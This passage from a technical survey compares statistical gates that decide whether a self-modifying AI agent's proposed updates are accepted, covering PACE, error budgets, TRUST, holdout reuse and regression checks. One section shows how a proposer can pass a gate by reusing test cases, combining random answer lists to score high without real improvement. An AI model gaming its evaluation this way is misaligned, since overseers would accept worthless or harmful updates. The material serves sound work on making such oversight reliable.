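The threshold of 20 follows from this. If we test very many useless candidates, each until its evidence reaches 20 or the cases run out, their average final evidence is at most 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those alone would push the average above 1, so at most 5% can pass. This result is called Ville's inequality, and it gives a threshold of 1/α for an error level of α.

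The argument holds however often the gate checks the evidence, so the gate may stop as soon as *E* reaches 20. The greedy rule lacks this protection. If the gate checked the scores after every claim and accepted the candidate the first time it was ahead, an equally good candidate would have a 73% chance of being accepted within 8 discordant claims, twice the chance with a single check at the end.

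A company that ends at 0.95 can also continue the gate from that value by running another 100 fresh claims. Eight wins in a row would then be enough to pass.

### Fixing the number of cases in advance

An older paired test, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, uses the same wins and losses, but the company checks them only once. It chooses the number of cases beforehand, runs them all, and calculates the probability that a candidate only as good as the current system would do at least this well. It accepts the candidate if that probability is below 5%. The probability is 36% for 5 wins and 3 losses, and about 1% for 11 wins and 2 losses.

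| Losses | Wins needed in the fixed-size test | Wins needed in PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 |

In most rows, PACE needs about three more wins than the fixed-size test because it lets the tester stop or continue at any time. The fixed-size test is less flexible, since a suite that is too small misses real gains and one that is too large wastes money on obvious ones. If a company has 40 stored cases and will run all of them anyway, it should probably use the fixed-size test. A sequential test such as PACE makes more sense when each case takes an hour of computing, or when new cases keep arriving.

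### How PACE performed

ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Each model solved school arithmetic problems under an editable prompt, and a separate language model proposed one edit per round. The gate used the same 40 development problems every round. Another 120 problems were used only to audit its decisions. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit problems did not rise, so accepting an edit that changed nothing counted as false.

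In the planted-improvement condition, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. In the other condition, no large improvement was available, and the model's answers varied at random from run to run. The results come from five random seeds for the first condition and three for the second.

| Condition and model | Acceptances per run, greedy | Acceptances per run, PACE | False share, greedy | Accuracy change in points, greedy | Accuracy change in points, PACE |
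|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, 1.5B | 3.4 | 1.0 | 42% | +57 | +57 |
| Planted, 3B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 30% | +54 | +74 |
| None, 0.5B | 20.7 | 0.3 | 82% | −5 | 0 |
| None, 1.5B | 15.3 | 0.3 | 72% | −3 | −1 |
| None, 3B | 13.3 | 0.0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In every run with a planted improvement, PACE accepted that edit and no others. It also used fewer evaluations, 1,712 against 2,080 for the 1.5B model. The 20-point advantage on the 3B model is less certain than it looks, because the greedy results varied by 30 points between seeds, and ZayxShawn does not claim a higher average. The pattern of false acceptances also appeared on a second arithmetic benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions.

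These results are good evidence against the greedy rule but weaker evidence for PACE in particular. Almost any test would detect a gain of 57 points, which is about 23 of the 40 development problems. The fixed-size paired test did just as well as PACE in the planted condition, and it also accepted fewer than one edit per run when there was no improvement to find. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault of about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them and greedy acceptance recovered all 18. The audit is also too noisy to reliably distinguish a 2-point gain from no gain on 120 problems, so some of the "false" acceptances may have been small improvements.

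ZayxShawn acknowledges that its experiments cover only prompt edits, one model family and one proposer, and that its 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so errors can still accumulate over a long run. The guarantee also assumes that a useless candidate has no better than an even chance on each discordant case, which fails if the proposer has tailored the update to those cases.

Later tests by other researchers support part of the account. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several gates on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, as background to their own rule. Over three benchmarks, 35% to 65% of the updates the greedy rule accepted brought no improvement, compared with 0 to 7% for PACE. But PACE accepted only about 4 to 16% of the candidates that were real improvements, while the greedy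 rule accepted 38 to 60%. The greedy agents ended with the higher score in four of the six settings. In those four, the greedy rule's many false acceptances hurt the score less than PACE's rejections of good updates did.

The claim that greedy acceptance makes agents worse is also shaky. Hu and Tang saw such a decline in exploratory runs on a task of sorting bank customers' messages. When they repeated the experiment with new seeds under a preregistered plan, the greedy runs ended 0.6 points below their starting instruction, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four of the eight had lost accuracy.

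### Gains too small to matter and gains too small to detect

With enough cases, a test for improvement will accept a candidate that gets only one more claim right in a thousand. A gain that small may not justify another permanent rule in the agent's prompt, so the company should decide on the smallest worthwhile gain before it sees any results. Cai and colleagues analyse a rule that requires the estimated gain, minus an allowance for error, to exceed a preset minimum. With 11 wins and 2 losses on 100 claims, the measured gain is 9 points and its standard error is about 3.5. The lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is then about 3.3 points, which exceeds a minimum of 2 points but not one of 5.

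That calculation requires a fixed number of claims. If the gate stops early after a streak of wins, the measured gain is usually too high, and the company needs another set of claims to estimate the true gain.

*RRSI* (2026) runs the unchanged harness several times before any updates to measure how much its score varies by chance, then compares a candidate's gain with that range. At the permissive end, *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) requires no gain. Its agent, which writes scripts for chip-design software, keeps each round of changes unless its pass rate on validation tasks falls by more than 5 points.

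The opposite problem, missing a real improvement, is harder to solve. A 2-point gain is worth having, since it would prevent 200 errors in every 10,000 claims at the expense company. If the two versions disagree on 8% of claims, a fixed-size paired test needs about 1,200 claims for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. If they disagree on 20%, it needs about 3,000, because new errors offset more of the new version's improvements. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) estimates that, on its 500 coding tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes four times as many, about 36.

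Collecting more cases does not always help PACE, because it stakes half of the evidence on each discordant case. A win multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so the evidence tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the discordant cases. In the example with 20% disagreement, a 2-point gain means the candidate wins only 55% of them. PACE would accept such a candidate at most about 16% of the time, even with unlimited claims. If it staked a tenth instead, with multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9, the evidence would reach 20 after about 600 discordant claims on average. In some of their runs, Hu and Tang tried a version that sets each stake from the results so far.

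### Adjusting the threshold to the proposer

Even when a test has a 5% error level, far more than 5% of the updates it accepts can be useless. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are real improvements and the test detects 5 of them. It may also accept up to 4 or 5 of the 90 useless ones. Nearly half of the accepted updates could then be worthless, although each useless candidate had at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

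If the company knows how good its proposer usually is, it can use that knowledge. Hu and Tang derive the measured gain at which accepting becomes worthwhile on average. In the simplest case, where the measurement errors of different candidates are independent, it is

$$\tau^*=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

Here μ is the average true effect of the proposals, *s* is the spread of their true effects, and *e* is the standard error of the measurement. The greedy threshold of zero is right only when μ is zero. In one of the paper's pilot runs, later rewrites lost 7.2 points on average, with a spread of 7.2. With those values, if two versions disagree on about 10% of questions, a candidate tested on 16 questions should gain at least 8.7 points to be accepted. With 256 questions, about half a point is enough.

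Hu and Tang compared the rules on single decisions, drawing fresh questions each time. The table gives the average change in true accuracy per decision, in points. The pilot-based row covers six settings, and the other rows cover seven.

| Rule | 16 questions | 64 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| Fixed-size paired test, 5% level | +0.06 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
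| PACE | +0.02 | +0.25 | +0.43 |
| Threshold based on a pilot run | +0.28 | +0.52 | +0.66 |
| Perfect knowledge of every candidate | +1.40 | +1.48 | +1.61 |

With 16 questions, the greedy rule made the system worse on average, and PACE avoided this mainly by accepting almost no candidates. With 128 questions, the greedy rule did about as well as either test. The number of questions mattered more than the choice of test. Even the pilot-based threshold captured less than half of the available improvement, and it needs a pilot run in which someone scores every candidate on a large separate set of questions. Its advantage did not carry over to complete runs, in which the gate used the same questions for every decision.

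## Controlling mistaken acceptances over many updates

A test with a 5% error level limits the risk from one useless candidate, but a self-modifying system may test dozens. Suppose the expense agent's proposer writes thirty candidates, none of them better than the incumbent, and the gate tests each one on its own fresh claims. If every candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

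$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79.$$

If the company knows it will run thirty tests, it can run each at a level of 0.05/30, or about 0.17%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false acceptance stays at or below 5%. But each candidate then needs more evidence. A candidate with no losses would need 10 wins instead of 5 in the fixed-size paired test, and 16 instead of 8 in PACE. The company must also know the number of tests in advance, and that number isn't fixed for an agent that keeps modifying itself.

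### One error budget for the whole run

Wu and colleagues designed their Statistical Gödel Machine for runs with no fixed end. The company chooses a total error budget δ, and the *k*-th test runs at the level

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

Because 1/[*k*(*k*+1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k*+1), the levels add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 0.05, the first test runs at 2.5%, the second at 0.83% and the tenth at 0.045%.

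The guarantee is that the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is at most δ. The proof is short. Let $H_k$ be the event that the *k*-th candidate is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the gate accepts it. A sound test accepts such a candidate with probability at most $\alpha_k$, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Adding up over all the tests gives

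$$P\Big(\bigcup_k (H_k\cap A_k)\Big)\le\sum_k P(H_k\cap A_k)\le\sum_k\alpha_k\le\delta.$$

The tests need not be independent, and the proposer may use everything it learned from earlier rounds, but each test must be sound given that history. If the company also keeps the same performance measure throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted update is a real gain and the agent's expected score never falls.

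The gate must record the level of each test before any results are available, and a rejected candidate uses up its share of the budget just as an accepted one does. Four candidates proposed in one round count as four tests. The count must also continue after a restart. A company that reset the count to *k* = 1 every month would have a new 5% risk each month, which could reach 46% over a year.

### What the budget costs in cases

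Wu and colleagues give a number of paired cases that is enough for one of their tests, a fixed-size test that works for any score between 0 and 1. If the true gain is μ and the company accepts a probability β of missing it, the test needs

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

For a gain of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting it, μ is 0.05 and β is 0.2, so the first factor is 800. At the first test, $\alpha_1$ = 0.025 and the bracket is 1.92 + 1.27 = 3.19. Its square is 10.2, so the test needs about 8,100 pairs.

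This figure is conservative because the formula does not assume anything about how often the two versions disagree. The paired test on wins and losses needs far fewer claims when they usually agree. The last column shows approximately how many it needs if the versions disagree on 20% of claims.

| Test | Level | Pairs by the formula | Pairs by the win-loss test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test at 5% | 5% | 7,200 | 490 |
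| First test under the budget | 2.5% | 8,100 | 630 |
| Tenth | 0.045% | 13,100 | 1,400 |
| Thirtieth | 0.0054% | 15,500 | 1,800 |

The level falls by a factor of 55 between the first test and the tenth, but the number of cases rises by only 60% in one column and slightly more than doubles in the other. The size of the gain affects the number of cases far more. By the formula, detecting a gain of 2 points at the first test would take about 51,000 pairs.

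The budget makes real gains even harder to detect when the company can't collect more cases for later tests. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, the true gain was 0.10 and each test could use at most 512 very noisy observations. Their test would detect the gain 28.7% of the time at a 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time as the tenth test under the budget. Changing the test would not have helped much, since no test at the level the budget allowed for the tenth test could have detected this gain more than 14.6% of the time.

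They also prove that if each test can use only a limited amount of evidence (in a precise sense), the gate will accept only a finite number of updates, even if the proposer keeps finding improvements forever. For 512 observations, their bound on that number contains a factor of 2⁵¹², which makes it too large to indicate when acceptances would stop. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng, Emerson and Simon had already described this loss of power to detect improvements in a 2021 study of how regulators might approve changes to medical prediction models.

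### Does the budget help in practice?

Wu and colleagues tested the budget in two simple settings where they knew the true value of every update. One was a routine that approximates integrals by cutting an interval into pieces, with updates that change the number of pieces. The score was the share of 36 functions that the routine integrated accurately enough. They ran each acceptance rule 2,000 times, with 40 proposed updates per run.

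| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain on 8 cases | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Careful testing clearly prevented errors here, and every run counted in the 76.5% accepted at least one harmful update. But the shared budget did no better than a separate 5% test for each candidate, and it required slightly more testing. When the researchers required a more accurate answer for each function, even the loosest rule made no false acceptances. All three rules then ended with the same score, so the extra testing had no benefit.

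In the other setting, a simulation, 30% of candidates had no effect and the rest were a mixture of gains and losses. Without the budget, 3.4% to 4.0% of runs had a false acceptance; with it, at most 0.2% did. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of updates that had no effect, since even the separate tests accepted a harmful update in at most one run out of 2,000.

With separate tests, the share of runs with a false acceptance stayed far below the 79% of the opening example, mainly because few useless candidates reached a full test. About 12 of the 40 candidates in each run had no effect, and a quick check on four observations removed all but about four of them. The tests also had an error rate well below their nominal level. With about four useless candidates tested per run, a false acceptance in 4% of runs is roughly 1% per test.

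The system accepted fewer useful updates with the budget than with separate tests. When the strong updates were worth 0.25, it accepted 5.0 useful updates per run instead of 5.4. When they were worth only 0.10, it accepted 0.3 instead of 1.3, and its final score was about a quarter as high, though the test itself was also weak at detecting gains this small. These results give a company that mainly fears harmful updates little reason to prefer the budget to a sound test of each candidate.

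### Using the same cases again

An error budget relies on each test being valid on its own. A test is not valid when the proposer has used earlier results on the same cases to design the candidate, and a stricter significance level does not fix this.

Suppose the suite contains 100 yes-or-no decisions. A proposer that knows nothing about them submits 100 lists of random answers, and the gate returns only the score of each list. About 46 lists will score above 50. The proposer combines those into a new list by taking their majority answer to each question. On average, the new list will get about 72 of the 100 decisions right, although it will still do no better than chance on new decisions. With 400 random lists, it would get about 88 right. A score of 88 would easily pass the next test under the budget of Wu and colleagues, whose level by then is about 0.00003%. The proposer can do this without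 seeing any of the cases because each score reveals a little about the answers.

Two papers from 2015 supplied the main remedies. *The Reusable Holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a program that controls the analyst's access to the hidden cases. The program compares the scores on the training and hidden cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. Otherwise, it returns only the training score. The analyst therefore learns about the hidden cases mainly when the training score is misleading.

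Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* addresses competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions to a public leaderboard. Their method publishes a new score only if it beats the team's best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of ten points, nearly all the random lists above would get the same reply, so the proposer could not tell which to keep. A gate that requires a clear gain and reports only "accepted" or "rejected" already provides part of this protection. But having so little feedback also makes it harder for the proposer to write good updates.

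Another option is to draw cases at random from a large pool after the candidate is final. Wu and colleagues did this in their image-recognition run. Both tests drew 25,000 times from the same 49,968 images, with repeats allowed. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses and passed. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but in the test it had 401 wins and 405 losses, so the gate rejected it. (A separate 5% test would have rejected it too.)

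Fresh draws keep the test sound for accuracy on the pool itself, no matter how often the same images come up, but they don't protect against a proposer that has learned the pool. If the pool were the 100 decisions above, new draws would only confirm that the majority list gets 72% of them right. The method therefore suits a company with tens of thousands of stored claims better than one with a few hundred.

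### When the proposer can reach too many designs

Wang and colleagues' paper on the statistical limits of self-improving agents gives a condition under which a gate can use one validation set for many updates. The set of all designs the system may ever reach must be fixed before anyone looks at the validation cases, and it must have a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases on which the designs in the set can produce every possible combination of answers.

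If the capacity is at least as large as the validation set, there may be a design that gets every validation case right, whatever the correct answers are. A high validation score is then no evidence that the design will work on new cases. Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that uses a polynomial to divide points on a line into two classes. A polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labels on 100 points, so a learner that raises the degree whenever the fit improves will eventually fit them all.

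Their main theorem states that a learner is guaranteed to learn from a finite sample, whatever the data look like, if and only if the reachable set has bounded capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. A single fixed agent has no capacity in this sense, because it gives only one answer to each case, but a collection of such agents may be able to fit anything.

To stay within the boundary, the proposed Two-Gate rule accepts a candidate only if it belongs to the fixed set and its validation error is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2*e* + τ. With high probability, *e* bounds the gap between measured and true error for every design in the set at once, and τ is the smallest worthwhile gain. Because *e* covers all the designs, the order in which the proposer tries them doesn't matter, nor does what it learned from earlier results. When this bound holds, every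 accepted update reduces the true error by at least τ. If the agent starts with an error rate of 20% and τ is 2 points, it can accept at most ten updates.

The size of *e* decides whether this is practical. For a list of *M* possible designs and *n* validation cases, a standard bound is

$$e=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 designs, 10,000 claims and δ = 0.05, *e* is 2.3 points, so a candidate must gain at least 4.6 points plus τ. If the agent can write any rule of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the set of designs is still finite, but *e* rises to 23 points and the required gain to 47 points plus τ. A gate with that threshold would reject almost every useful edit to a prompt.

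The theorem covers the worst possible data, so it does not show that an agent with an unlimited range of designs will fail on real work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large models often perform well on new cases despite their capacity. They also consider how to measure the capacity of complete agents in a usable way an open problem. In practice, the more freely a proposer can rewrite the agent, the weaker a gain on old cases is as evidence of improvement, and the more the company needs to test it on new ones.

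### Limiting the share of bad updates

TRUST, the acceptance rule of Gao and colleagues, has a less demanding aim. It allows some mistaken acceptances but limits their share among all accepted updates. An acceptance counts as mistaken if the candidate's true score is below the incumbent's by at least a tolerated loss ε. If *R* is the number of accepted updates and *F* the number of mistaken ones, the false evolution rate is

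$$\text{FER}_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The company chooses a budget *q*, and TRUST keeps this expected share at or below *q*. It tests each candidate with an e-value. Each test at level α subtracts α/(*R* + 1) from the budget, where *R* is the number of updates accepted so far, so later tests at the same level use less of the budget after each acceptance. If a budget of 0.30 is divided equally over 30 rounds, each round can use 0.01. That allows a level of 1% for the first test and 5% for a test after four acceptances.

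This charge is enough because a mistaken acceptance after *R* earlier acceptances adds at most 1/(*R* + 1) to the final share. Its expected contribution is therefore at most the charge, and the charges add up to at most *q*.

In the full system, a language model reads the history and decides which candidates should get more of the budget. The guarantee holds even if the model chooses badly, because it has to choose before the test begins. The model's benefit is uncertain, since the final score was 44.9% with it and 43.8% without it, and each figure had a standard error of more than one percentage point.

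TRUST also allows for the possibility that a bad candidate will score too well on cases used in earlier rounds. The gate requires a higher score in proportion to the chance that the next case has been used before. In the main experiments, the tolerated loss was 10 points, but the gate tested against a loss of 8 points when every remaining case had been used before. The guarantee therefore assumes that reuse makes an unacceptable candidate look no more than 2 points better than the 10-point limit. Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate the right allowance from data, and with a proposer like the one with the random lists, the gain from reuse could easily exceed it.

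Gao and colleagues tested TRUST in the same six settings as PACE, with five runs of 30 rounds in each. The benchmarks were HotpotQA (questions that need several documents), DROP (reading with some arithmetic) and APPS (programming). The validation sets had 200 examples and the final tests 300. Gao and colleagues also ran two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. The table gives the final gain in points, using the more successful version of the Statistical Gödel Machine.

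| Benchmark and model | Greedy | PACE | Statistical Gödel Machine | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 10.8 | 26.5 |

On average, 45.59% of the updates that the greedy rule accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. This count is stricter than the guarantee because it treats every update without a gain as a mistake. The average final gains were much closer, at 23.6 points for the greedy rule and 24.8 for TRUST, with standard errors of a point or more in most settings. TRUST's clearer benefit was stability, as the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged less than 0.1 points, compared with 5.0 under the greedy rule.

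One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine never accepted an update, and the other accepted three in 30 runs, or about 900 proposals. This is unsurprising, because with 200 cases and δ = 0.05, the formula for the required gain gives 19 points at the first attempt and 28 at the tenth for that kind of test. The averages and standard errors in the table imply that each of the three updates raised the score by 27 to 29 points, as much as TRUST gained in a whole run on the same tasks. The strict gates were therefore missing very large improvements.

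The settings behind TRUST's results were permissive. With a tolerated loss of 0.10, an update that takes the expense agent from 80 correct claims in 100 to 71 does not count as a mistake, and such losses can build up over several updates. With a budget of 0.30, up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, may lose more than 0.10. Given enough cases, a gate with this tolerance is likely to accept an update that has no effect. The experimental results were far better than these limits, but the guarantee does not ensure that another proposer would do as well.

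### No mistakes at all, or few of them

Suppose a system accepts 40 updates in a year and two of them are worthless. The run fails the standard of Wu and colleagues, whose guarantee covers even a single false acceptance, but it meets that of Gao and colleagues, because 5% is well within a budget of 30%.

Limiting the expected share of mistakes among accepted updates is closer to limiting the chance of any mistaken acceptance when the proposer produces few acceptable candidates. If every candidate is unacceptable, the share of mistakes is 100% as soon as the gate accepts anything, so limiting the expected share to 30% is the same as limiting the chance of any acceptance to 30%.

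A limit on the share of mistaken acceptances makes sense when updates are numerous and easy to undo, and a useless one does little harm. For an agent that drafts code in a sandbox, for example, rejecting real improvements does more harm than accepting a pointless rule, which people can delete later. The stricter aim fits a system that makes few changes, has plenty of test cases and could do lasting damage with one mistake. It suits the expense agent's payment rules, but probably not its rules for wording emails.

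Both approaches count mistakes regardless of size. An update that lowers the score by half a point and one that pays every claim twice each count as one mistake, so the company needs separate protection against rare but severe errors. Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers the average score and, as they acknowledge, does not limit catastrophic losses.

### Updates that change the data

An update can change the work a system receives, whereas so far the candidate and the incumbent have faced the same kind of work. Suppose the expense agent starts approving taxi receipts under €20 without question. Employees notice, and within a month they submit more of these receipts, some for journeys they never made. The company tested the update on claims from people who did not yet know about the rule, so the test did not measure this change in behaviour.

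Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to allow for this in SEA, a coding agent built around a frozen language model. Its gate runs both versions on the same tasks with matched random seeds and calculates *L*, a lower confidence bound on the gain. It accepts the candidate if

$$L-sW\ge -c,$$

where *W* is the distance between the two versions' score distributions, *s* is a number for how strongly the data respond to a change in the agent, and *c* is a small tolerated loss. The gate takes its error levels from a budget with no fixed end, as Wu and colleagues do, but divides it differently. It spends about 61% of the budget on the first test and is then stricter than their schedule until roughly the fiftieth.

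The correction has three weaknesses. The distance *W* comes from scores on one batch of tasks, so it is at best an indirect sign of how future tasks will change. It is also never smaller than the difference between the two average scores, so the gate penalises improvement itself. If *s* is 0.5, a measured gain of 6 points loses at least 3 to the correction. Finally, nobody knows the right value of *s*, which Sengupta sets by hand, stating that no method of estimating it during a run comes with its own guarantee.

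The experiments provide little evidence about the gate. Sengupta left it out of the main runs because one round of testing took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for all the other components combined. In the one run that tested the gate alone, it accepted no edits. The system still solved 36 of 52 coding tasks in that run, the most of any configuration, compared with 29 in a control run with all the algorithms switched off. Since the gate had changed nothing, Sengupta attributes the high count to chance.

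It is not yet known whether any gate can keep its error guarantee when updates shift the data. Sengupta builds on published results for each component but only conjectures that the combination is safe. Such a gate may still work. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) show that when predictions influence what they predict, repeated retraining still converges if the data respond weakly enough to each change. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee would need a new argument if the data changed, and that giving each period its own error budget would not supply one.

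A company can at least measure the effect directly by introducing the taxi rule in a randomly chosen half of its departments and comparing the two halves after a few months, when employees have had time to adapt. Each department counts as one observation, however many claims it submits, so a company with twelve departments would detect only a large effect.

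## Regressions: what counts as breaking something that worked

The tests described so far measure only the average gain, so they can accept, with full statistical confidence, an update that makes the expense agent mishandle claims it used to handle correctly. The gate needs a separate check to catch these regressions, and the company has to decide what that check should measure.

The gate can test for regressions in at least four ways. It can check whether the total score has fallen, count the previously solved cases that the candidate now fails, check whether any metric on any case has fallen by more than a set margin, or calculate the share of the incumbent's solved cases that the candidate fails.

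Suppose a grader scores each of 100 claims from 0 to 1 and counts a claim as solved at 0.70 or above. An example gate allows no fall in the total score, no lost cases, no fall of 0.05 or more on any claim, and a loss of at most 10% of the solved cases. Candidates A, B and C are compared with an incumbent that solves 80 claims, and D with one that solves 10.

| Candidate | Claims repaired and broken | Change in total | Solved cases lost | Largest fall on one claim | Share of solved cases lost |
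|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 4 | +5 (pass) | 4 (fail) | 0.60 (fail) | 5% (pass) |
| B | 0 and 1 | −1 (fail) | 1 (fail) | 0.03 (pass) | 1.25% (pass) |
| C | 2 and 0 | +2 (pass) | 0 (pass) | 0.20 (fail) | 0% (pass) |
| D | 9 and 4 | +5 (pass) | 4 (fail) | 0.60 (fail) | 40% (fail) |

Each candidate gets a different set of verdicts. Candidate B loses a claim whose score fell from 0.71 to 0.68, a drop smaller than the margin. Candidate C's score on one claim drops from 0.95 to 0.75, but the claim still counts as solved. A and D repair and break the same number of claims, but D breaks 40% of the claims its incumbent had solved.

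### Negative flips in earlier model updates

Researchers studied regressions in ordinary model updates before they studied them in self-modifying agents. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. They trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each version is right in half of those disagreements, replacing one with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of the images and fixes errors on another 5.2%, leaving accuracy unchanged.

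More accurate models reduce regressions but don't eliminate them. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early deep network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the images were still negative flips, meaning that AlexNet had classified them correctly and ResNet-152 did not. *MUSCLE* (2024) also reports negative flips in language model updates, at rates above 60% in the worst cases, and finds more of them when the overall gain is small. Self-modifying systems may therefore be prone to regressions, since most of their updates bring small gains.

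If the update changes the model's weights, training can prevent some of these losses before the candidate reaches the gate. Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues instead mix the weights of the old and new models in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), and report fewer flips with no loss of the accuracy gain. People chose the updates in all of this work, so it shows how retraining affects individual cases but not how a self-retraining system would behave.

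An update can also worsen just one property of a system. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes lost accuracy from lost robustness, where the new model mishandles a manipulated input that the old one handled correctly. For example, an expense agent could get better at processing ordinary receipts but worse at spotting doctored ones, and a test suite without doctored receipts would show only the improvement.

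### Comparing totals on two sets of tasks

*Self-Harness* uses the simplest of the four measures, the total, but applies it separately to the tasks that the proposer sees and to those that stay hidden from it. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ are the changes in the number of passes on the visible and hidden sets, the gate accepts an edit when

$$\Delta_{\text{in}}\ge 0,\qquad \Delta_{\text{ho}}\ge 0,\qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}},\Delta_{\text{ho}})>0.$$

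An edit must improve the score on at least one set of tasks, visible or hidden, and lower it on neither. Each version attempts every task twice, and the gate adds up the passes for each set. The gate rejects an edit that gains ten passes on the visible tasks but loses one on the hidden tasks, even though the total rises.

Within each set, however, repairs can hide losses. On SWE-bench Verified, the GLM-5 model's pass rate on the hidden tasks rose from 48.5% to 50.0% between the first harness and the last. There were 33 tasks with two attempts each, so passes rose from 32 to 33 out of 66. The new harness may have gained one pass and lost none, or gained ten and lost nine, and the rule treats both the same.

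The rule can also accept useless edits by chance. If a useless edit has a 10% chance of leaving the score on each set unchanged, and is otherwise equally likely to raise or lower it, the edit passes with probability 0.55² − 0.10², or about 29%. When several edits pass in one round, the published *Self-Harness* algorithm merges them and adopts the merged harness without first comparing it with the incumbent, so it would miss a regression that appears only when two edits are combined.

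The final harness beat the initial one on both sets in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, with overall gains of 3.5 to 40.6 percentage points. The score for GLM-5 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several everyday apps, rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. Its final harness had two new rules. One required it to read every page of records before changing any, and the other separated tasks that call for an action from those that call for an answer. The gains on the hidden tasks are probably somewhat too high because the gate reused those tasks, but a rise of 40 points is too large to be luck.

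### Charging for each lost case

The loop of Yang and colleagues in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* looks at individual cases. Each version gets a selection score

$$\tilde{s}=s-2\rho,$$

where *s* is the share of the 20 development tasks that it solves and ρ is the share of the incumbent's solved tasks that it fails. Say the incumbent solves 10 tasks, and a candidate repairs 4 and breaks 1. It solves 13, so *s* is 0.65, but ρ is 0.10 and the selection score is 0.45. The incumbent keeps its place with 0.50. The candidate would have needed more than five repairs to make up for that one loss.

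The penalty for losing a task is largest when the incumbent solves few tasks, which is when losses matter least. In the C++ runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the starting harness solved only 2 of the 20 tasks, and the first round of edits raised the score from 10% to 62.5%. If that round had lost one of the two solved tasks, ρ would have been 0.5 and the penalty 1.0, so the selection score would have been negative despite a gain of more than 50 percentage points.

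Before each test, the proposer must also predict which tasks its edit should fix and which it might break. The next round records which predictions came true and which losses nobody predicted. An unpredicted loss is a useful warning that the proposer may have misunderstood its own edit. But the prediction record is not a strict test. For the C++ edit above, it lists one predicted fix that happened, four that didn't, and no unpredicted losses. Yang and colleagues still count the prediction as confirmed because the overall score rose, and they call this the typical case.

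Their loop may keep working on a version that scores slightly worse than the best so far. A drop of up to 0.12 does not count against that version. On 20 tasks, 0.12 is about two tasks, and one run can easily fail that many through bad luck. The loop goes back to the best version after two rounds without improvement, or immediately after a drop of 0.25. At the end, it returns the version with the best score, or the starting harness if no later version matched it.

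Yang and colleagues argue that this last step makes a negative gain impossible, but the protection covers only the 20 development tasks. On held-out tasks, 17 of the 24 combinations of language and model improved, two did not change and five got worse. The largest fall was 7.1 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Python, with a standard error of 4.2, so it may be due to chance. In the seven languages other than Python, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 24 to 80 points and DeepSeek by 15 to 31. GPT-5-mini showed no clear gain in any language. The penalty's contribution is unknown because the researchers ran the loop only once per setting and did not test a version without the penalty.

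### Checking every metric of every replayed case

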